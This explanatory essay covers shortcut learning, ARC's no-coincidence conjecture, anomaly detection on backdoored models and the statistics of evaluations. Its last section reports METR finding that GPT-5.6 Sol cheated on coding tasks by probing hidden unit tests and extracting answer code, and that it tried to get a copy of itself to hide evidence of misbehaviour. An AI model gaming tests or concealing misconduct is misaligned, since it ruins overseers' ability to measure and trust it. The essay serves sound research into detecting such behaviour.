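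The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which take 3n bits as input and give a different 3n-bit output for every input. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of their outputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so there should be about a thousand such outputs. The probability of there being none is about e^(−1,024), or 10^(−445).

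Some circuits do have this property for an obvious reason. A circuit that reverses every bit, for example, turns final zeros into final ones. The conjecture is that there is always a reason of some kind. More precisely, it claims that there is an efficient checking program that receives a circuit and a string of advice, such that

- for every circuit with the property, there is some advice of reasonable length that the program accepts;
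- for 99 per cent of random circuits, there is no advice that it accepts.

The figure of 99 per cent allows the checker some mistakes. ARC points out that if the checker were never allowed to accept a circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none, which most computer scientists doubt. Many also expect the weaker conjecture, which allows mistakes, to be false.

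ARC chose this version after discarding simpler ones. One used circuits with a single output bit and counted it as a coincidence if the output was always 1. But a checker could test that on a few random inputs without looking at the circuit's structure. In the final version, an input that breaks the pattern can be too rare to find by sampling.

Carmichael numbers illustrate the kind of advice the no-coincidence conjecture is about. The number 561 passes the Fermat test for every base, and the advice "3, 11, 17" explains this apparent coincidence. A checker only has to multiply the three primes and apply Korselt's criterion. In this case Miller–Rabin can also find the advice, because the unexpected square roots of 1 yield factors. The conjecture is only that advice exists, not that anyone can find it, so it leaves open the same gap between existence and derivation that the reader of Christiano's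 post identified.

The conjecture also doesn't imply that mechanisms can always be told apart. A valid explanation of why a model usually predicts good footage might cover both an intact diamond and tampered cameras without separating them. The conjecture matters to ARC because a developer who cannot explain a model's normal behaviour has nothing to compare unusual cases with. According to the Alignment Forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023, bases its research agenda partly on it, and has not worked on it directly for some time.

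*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, under an additional assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) take a step towards replacing the circuits with neural networks. They need random networks whose outputs on different inputs are almost independent, because otherwise a rare pattern of outputs would not be surprising.

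They show that in very wide networks this requires an activation function whose average output is zero when its input is drawn from a standard normal distribution. ReLU fails this condition because its output is never negative, but subtracting its average, about 0.4, fixes this. Suppose two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5. By their formula, the correlation rises to 0.61 after one ReLU layer and 0.68 after two, and eventually approaches 1. With the shifted ReLU, it falls to 0.43 and then 0.36, and eventually approaches 0.

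Dunbar and Aaronson argue that if the no-coincidence conjecture is true, rare behaviour leaves structure that researchers can hope to find. If it is false, circuits that nobody can interpret may be common, and AI models may contain some. They do not try to prove the conjecture. Their theorem covers networks with random weights, but training selects weights for what they do, so a trained network might have more structure to find, or structure of a different kind.

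### Where the conjecture about mechanisms stands

Work on the conjecture in Christiano's post has progressed less. The conjecture is part of a wider project called mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to notice when a model produces an output by an unusual mechanism. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one researcher's view rather than an official one, lists this project as an optional part of the agenda and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has stated the underlying hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it.

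One difficulty is deciding what counts as an unusual mechanism. Suppose every burglar in the training data used a drill, but a new burglar uses a method nobody has seen before, and the AI system stops him in an equally new way. The diamond is safe for a slightly different reason than before, so a detector that flags every new mechanism would raise a false alarm.

ARC has considered separating such cases by checking whether the cameras disagree when half of a plan's steps are removed. If the plan replaces the footage from two cameras, the incomplete version may leave one showing a diamond and the other an empty vault. Removing half the steps of an honest plan may lead to a theft, but the cameras will still agree about it. One known weakness of this check is that a plan to hire someone else to tamper may simply fail when it is incomplete, without producing any contradiction. Another is that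 an honest plan to defend the cameras against a burglar can look like tampering, because removing half its steps can leave one camera unprotected.

ARC has also changed how it plans to handle obfuscation. Most cryptographers believe that strong obfuscation is possible, so a finished network could in principle hide its workings from any efficient analysis. *A Mike's-Eye View* therefore proposes watching the network throughout training and recording each new piece of structure as it appears. This follows Christiano's argument that the process that finds a scrambled program can also find the key, but the plan is to collect the key during training. According to the overview, ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into useful advice.

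Most of the recent progress has been on the narrower goal of estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights without assuming that unseen inputs resemble seen ones. In an example from the overview, every number below 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 520 numbers in a random sample of 1,000 score +1 and 480 score −1, the sample's net score is 40. Ordinary sampling divides this by 1,000 to get an estimate of 0.04. The alternative starts from an argument that the two scores are about equally common and treats each number's score as independent of the others. It therefore assumes that the unsampled numbers add nothing to the net score, and divides 40 by 2^30 to get about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero, so the second estimate is much better here. It would be badly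 wrong if the scores had a pattern that the argument missed, which is why ARC needs advice about structure.

The talk *Low probability estimation*, on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this as a move to simpler models, such as small networks with random weights. The mathematics is then manageable, but such networks have not learned a shortcut or a stronger solution.

### Experiments with planted mechanisms

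Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on models they had deliberately given a second mechanism. They fine-tuned two language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names such as "Alice", and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 names such as "Bob". The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then had to recognise when a model was using the faulty rule on harder questions with names they had not seen.

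The score is the probability that a detector rates a random Bob-like case as more suspicious than a random Alice-like one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. These are the highest scores that any of the detectors achieved:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.76 | 0.74 |

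No detector worked well for every task and both models. The highest scores also overstate how well the method would work on a new task, because someone using it would not know in advance which detector or layer to choose. On the population task, the easy and hard questions almost always had opposite correct answers, which may have interfered with the detectors.

The faulty rule sometimes gave the right answer, so the experiment also tested whether detectors could identify these lucky answers. One type of detector measured how far a model's internal activity was from its average on normal examples. On Mistral, it scored 0.83 on average when the faulty rule and the correct method gave the same answer, and 0.79 when they gave different answers. On Llama, the scores were 0.75 and 0.71. Detection therefore did not require a wrong answer, but the detectors may have been responding to the type of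 name rather than the faulty reasoning. Johnston and colleagues found that detection was usually easier when each group had only one name, which suggests that names had revealed the answer in earlier versions of the task.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid looking at internal activity. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect a small set of examples on which the model is known to work normally.
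2. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by changing its weights at random, within limits that keep them close to the original.
3. For each copy, record the loss on the trusted examples and on the new input, using the original model's own answer as the label.
4. Flag the new input if its loss does not rise and fall together with the losses on the trusted examples.

If a model recognises the aeroplanes in two pictures by their wings, a change that damages its ability to detect wings should increase the loss on both. If it calls a third picture an aeroplane because of a planted checkerboard pattern, that answer depends on different weights, so the loss on that picture should change independently.

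The researchers tested the method on a standard collection of image models with planted triggers, using a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5 and perfect protection scores 1. When 5 per cent of the training pictures were poisoned, the method scored 0.93 and the next best scored 0.83. When 0.1 per cent were poisoned, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. For methods that rate each input, the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best score, which a developer without labelled attacks could not do.

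The results on language models were stronger. One model gave a hostile reply whenever a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98 at distinguishing these cases, on the same scale as the detectors for quirky models, while the best of four detectors based on internal activity scored 0.76. For another model, trained to make its internal activity look normal, the scores were 1.00 and 0.91. But that training was aimed at detectors based on internal activity, and the comparison did not include a model trained to evade the new method. The training is also much weaker than the cryptographic obfuscation Christiano had in mind.

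Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes more computation than competing methods and needs a trusted set of examples in which both the outputs and the mechanisms behind them are known to be normal. A developer who mistakes a shortcut for normal behaviour would include examples of it in the trusted set.

In all these experiments, the unusual behaviour had a trigger, and the network had to learn to respond to it. A network that runs the Fermat test has no such trigger. It applies the same weights in the same way to a prime and to a Carmichael number, so small changes to those weights would probably affect the loss on both together, and the method would not flag the Carmichael number. Similarly, a network that has learned the short leap-year rule calls 1900 a leap year by the same calculation that gives the right answer for 1896. The answer for 1900 is wrong only because the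 calendar treats that year differently, and the network does not represent that difference.

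## What an evaluation can show about a trained model

If a network's internal activity does not show which of its right answers are lucky, a developer can still judge the model by its answers. The usual evidence is a high score on a random sample of inputs. This score gives an upper bound on the model's error rate, but the bound is often too loose to rule out a shortcut.

### What a perfect score rules out

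Suppose a model answers n random inputs and gets all of them right. If its true error rate is ε, the chance of this is (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

ε = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A model with an error rate of 3/n or more would get a perfect score on n questions at most 5 per cent of the time. After a perfect score, we can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 3/n. For 10,000 questions, this limit is 0.03 per cent. At 99 per cent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

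A Fermat test that tries enough bases is wrong only on Carmichael numbers, and Pinch counts 646 of them below a billion. The limit of 0.03 per cent is about 460 times their rate, so 10,000 correct answers in that range are just what we would expect from the Fermat test. An evaluation needs far more inputs to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one disagreement input:

| Inputs drawn at random from | Share of disagreement inputs | Inputs needed |
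|---|---|---|
| A 400-year calendar cycle | 3 in 400 | 398 |
| Numbers below 10^9 that pass the Fermat test for every base | 1 in 79,000 | 236,000 |
| All whole numbers below 10^9 | 1 in 1.5 million | 4.6 million |
| All whole numbers below 10^18 | 1 in 710 billion | 2.1 trillion |

A developer who suspects the right shortcut can run the Fermat test on random numbers herself and evaluate the model only on the numbers that pass. As the second row shows, this cuts the number of answers she has to check by a factor of about 20.

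The limit also holds only if she did not use the same evaluation to choose the model. If she evaluates M models and keeps one with a perfect score, the chance that at least one of them was lucky is at most M × e^(−εn). The limit then becomes ln(M/0.05)/n, or about 7.6/n for 100 models. That is still a useful guarantee, but choosing among inputs can weaken it much more.

### Searching for an input that passes

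Suppose someone uses the Fermat test to find a prime below a billion with some extra property. The rates in the second row of this table are hypothetical:

| | Primes | Carmichael numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Count below a billion | 50,847,534 | 646 |
| Share with the property | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 |
| Expected number with the property | 5.1 | 64.6 |

About 93 per cent of the numbers that pass the Fermat test and have the property are composite. The test is as accurate on random numbers as before, but the search has discarded nearly all the numbers that the test classifies correctly.

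There is a general limit on how bad this can get. If a search keeps a share s of all inputs, the errors among those it keeps cannot outnumber the errors in total, so the error rate among them is at most

ε / s

In the example, the search keeps about 70 numbers in a billion, and ε/s, the upper bound on the error rate among them, is about 9. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the high score on random numbers guarantees nothing about the numbers found. If a search keeps one input in a million, a developer needs 300 million correct answers on random inputs to be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of the inputs it keeps are errors.

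This is a worst case. A property that has nothing to do with the shortcut leaves the error rate as it was. In the primality example, the property would have to be 79,000 times as common among Carmichael numbers as among primes before half the finds were composite, which may sound far-fetched. But an innocent-looking search can do even worse. Suppose someone looks for prime values of

1296k³ + 396k² + 36k + 1

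for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. With the Fermat test, the first three finds are 1,729, 172,081 and 294,409, and all three are Carmichael numbers. The formula is equal to (6k + 1)(12k + 1)(18k + 1), so it never gives a prime, and every number the search finds is a mistake.

### Equal scores, different rules

A score also cannot distinguish between models that do equally well on the evaluation. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) drew attention to this problem, which they called underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score about the same on new data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. Training on the years 1901 to 2099 is underspecified because both leap-year rules fit those years.

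In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for the rule a model used to get a very high score. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each example listed the planets' positions at regular intervals, and the model had to predict the next position. On new examples, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always giving the average.

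The simulation followed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To find out whether the model had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small amount of data from a new task. A model that already relies on masses and distances should need few examples to learn a simple function of them.

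The new task was to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which ignores both the distance and the other mass. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

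Their work on the board game Othello suggests what such models may learn instead. They trained models to predict the next move from the list of moves so far, and then trained one of them further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The original training only required the model to name a legal move, so it did not penalize confusing two such boards.

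The failure on orbits partly reflects the input format. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own random starting representation, so neighbouring positions began training with representations no more alike than those of distant ones. After training, a linear probe, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, recovered the coordinates from these representations with an R² of only about 0.86. A network that represents positions this badly cannot accurately compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

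Liu and colleagues trained transformers on a simplified version of the task with ordinary coordinates, and added noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to cope with small errors. What the networks learned then depended on how many past positions they could use:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
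| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network apparently fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit and continued along it, as Kepler did. With two, it computed the force, as Newton did.

The network that used ellipses also made more accurate predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its lower sensitivity to noise. A developer who chose between the two networks by accuracy would therefore have rejected the one that computed the force. On these data, neither network had learned a shortcut, because every orbit is an ellipse. The two methods would give different answers if, for example, two heavy planets pulled each other out of their elliptical orbits. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based model to work better in unfamiliar situations, but they present this as speculation.

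### What each remedy can detect

Developers have several ways to look beyond the score. They differ in what someone has to know beforehand and in what they can reveal:

| Remedy | What the developer needs | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement inputs built on purpose | A particular shortcut to suspect, and correct labels | That shortcut, often with very few inputs |
| Retraining with several seeds | Computing power and unlabelled inputs | A rule that some runs learn and others don't |
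| Shifted inputs | Correct labels for the new inputs | A rule that fails more often after the shift |
| Inspecting the internal computation | A quantity to look for | Whether the network represents that quantity |
| Having a model write a program | A model able to propose a good program | Any flaw that a reader can find in the code |

Disagreement inputs are by far the most efficient remedy when the developer suspects the right shortcut. A single Carmichael number exposes a network that runs the Fermat test, whereas a random evaluation would need millions of numbers. Pinch's list contains more than a million Carmichael numbers, and the formula above gives new ones of any length in case the network has memorised the list. Whenever 6k + 1, 12k + 1 and 18k + 1 are all prime, their product is a Carmichael number. By the usual estimates, a computer would have to try about 26,000 values of k to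 find one with 100 digits. If k is odd, the product also passes the test that halves the exponent once, for every base that shares no factor with the product, so it exposes a network that uses that shortcut too.

In Chou and Hoang's experiments, testing on inputs where the shortcut and the stronger solution give different answers identified the networks that had learned only the shortcut. But a perfect score on Carmichael numbers would not show whether a network misclassifies other composites.

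A developer who doesn't suspect any particular shortcut can still retrain the network with several seeds, give all the networks the same unlabelled inputs, and look at the inputs on which their answers differ. In the grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues, six-layer networks that had learned different rules would disagree on some sentences, and anyone reading the questions they produced could see which were right.

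If one run in ten learns the stronger solution, five runs have only a 41 per cent chance of including both it and the shortcut. The comparison is also useless when every run learns the same shortcut, as happened in Shah and colleagues' experiments. A network that learned the Fermat test and one that learned Miller–Rabin would disagree on only one random number in 1.5 million, so the developer would again need 4.6 million numbers to have a good chance of seeing a difference, although she would not have to label them.

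Shifted inputs come from a different distribution, such as longer numbers or pictures from another source. In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, tests on longer numbers revealed differences between networks that scores on shorter numbers would have hidden. A shift helps only if it makes inputs on which the shortcut and the stronger solution disagree more common. For primality, the obvious shift is to larger numbers, but Carmichael numbers are much rarer there, so a network that runs the Fermat test would score even higher after the shift.

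Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probing requires knowing what to look for. Inspection worked for them because they knew both candidate rules and could look for the force and the ellipse. Vafa and colleagues raise another objection to probes, that finding a quantity inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. This applies to the orbit results, where a probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9 even from the network that fitted ellipses. In that simulation the force depends only on the planet's position, which the network receives as input, so some trace of the force would be present whatever rule the network followed.

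A written program allows stronger checks. The program-proposing method of Singhal and colleagues, which produced a Miller–Rabin primality test, records every program it tries, so people can see which simpler rules it rejected and why. They can also prove properties of the program it chooses. On several tasks, the programs worked on inputs far longer than the training examples.

For Miller–Rabin, the proof gives a much better guarantee than any evaluation could. With 20 independent random bases, an odd composite number above 9 passes with probability at most 4^(−20), or about one in a trillion. Showing an error rate that low by testing random inputs would take more than three trillion correct answers. The proof also applies to each composite number separately, so a search that checks a million of them has at most about a one in a million chance of accepting any, however it picks the numbers,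 as long as it draws new random bases for each.

### Incomplete unit tests

Most programs come without such a proof, and developers check them with unit tests, which run the program on particular inputs and compare the results with the expected outputs. Developers can also use unit tests to train a model that writes code. The model writes many programs, each program that passes earns a reward, and training makes the rewarded programs more likely. A set of unit tests is incomplete if a wrong program can pass every test in it. For programs that test whether a number is prime, almost any set without a Carmichael number is incomplete.

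A small calculation shows how incomplete unit tests can reinforce a shortcut. Suppose a model that is asked for a primality test writes the Fermat test 60 per cent of the time, Miller–Rabin 30 per cent of the time and a broken program otherwise. These rates are hypothetical, and we can assume that both tests use enough bases. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each program has an adjustable score, and the probability of writing it is proportional to e^score. The slope of the average reward with respect to a program's score is then

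probability of the program × (its reward − the average reward)

A program earns 1 if it passes every unit test and 0 otherwise. If the Fermat test passes them all, the average reward is 0.9. If the developer adds the number 561 to the unit tests, the Fermat test fails and the average drops to 0.3.

| Program | Probability | Slope with incomplete unit tests | Slope after adding 561 |
|---|---|---|---|
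| Fermat test | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.1 = +0.06 | 0.6 × (−0.3) = −0.18 |
| Miller–Rabin | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.1 = +0.03 | 0.3 × 0.7 = +0.21 |
| Broken program | 0.1 | 0.1 × (−0.9) = −0.09 | 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.03 |

With incomplete unit tests, the Fermat test and Miller–Rabin earn the same reward, but the Fermat test's score rises twice as fast because the model already writes it twice as often. Training therefore increases the shortcut's lead over the stronger solution. Adding one input on which the two algorithms disagree, such as 561, is enough to reverse this, provided the model already writes Miller–Rabin some of the time. If it never does, adding 561 only removes the reward for the Fermat test and leaves training with no better solution to reinforce.

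### Shortcuts and exploits

A program can also pass unit tests without solving the task, for example by finding and copying the expected outputs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observed this in June 2026 when it measured the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions, and this code revealed information about the unit tests that the model was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

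METR calls this cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The definition doesn't depend on what the model intends. It doesn't cover a model that submits the Fermat test as its best attempt at a primality test, because that program calculates its answer from the number it receives and would do the same if nobody were scoring it.

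The developer can tell a shortcut from an exploit by changing the unit tests. If she replaces them with new ones of the same kind and keeps the new answers secure, the Fermat test will score as well as before, while a program that copied the old answers will fail. If she instead adds Carmichael numbers but leaves the answers exposed, the Fermat test will fail and a program that looks up the answers will still pass. Better test inputs therefore help against shortcuts, but stopping an exploit requires a more secure scorer.

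METR was trying to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the evaluation as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The result depended heavily on what METR did with the attempts in which it had detected cheating:

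| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors, based partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

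GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard set-up. METR's post does not establish whether training with incomplete unit tests caused this, and METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

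METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. It would worry more about a future model that appeared to cheat much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. In one of the incidents OpenAI had already shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. According to METR, a traditional evaluation before release cannot show whether a model has stopped misbehaving or only become better at hiding it, and finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.
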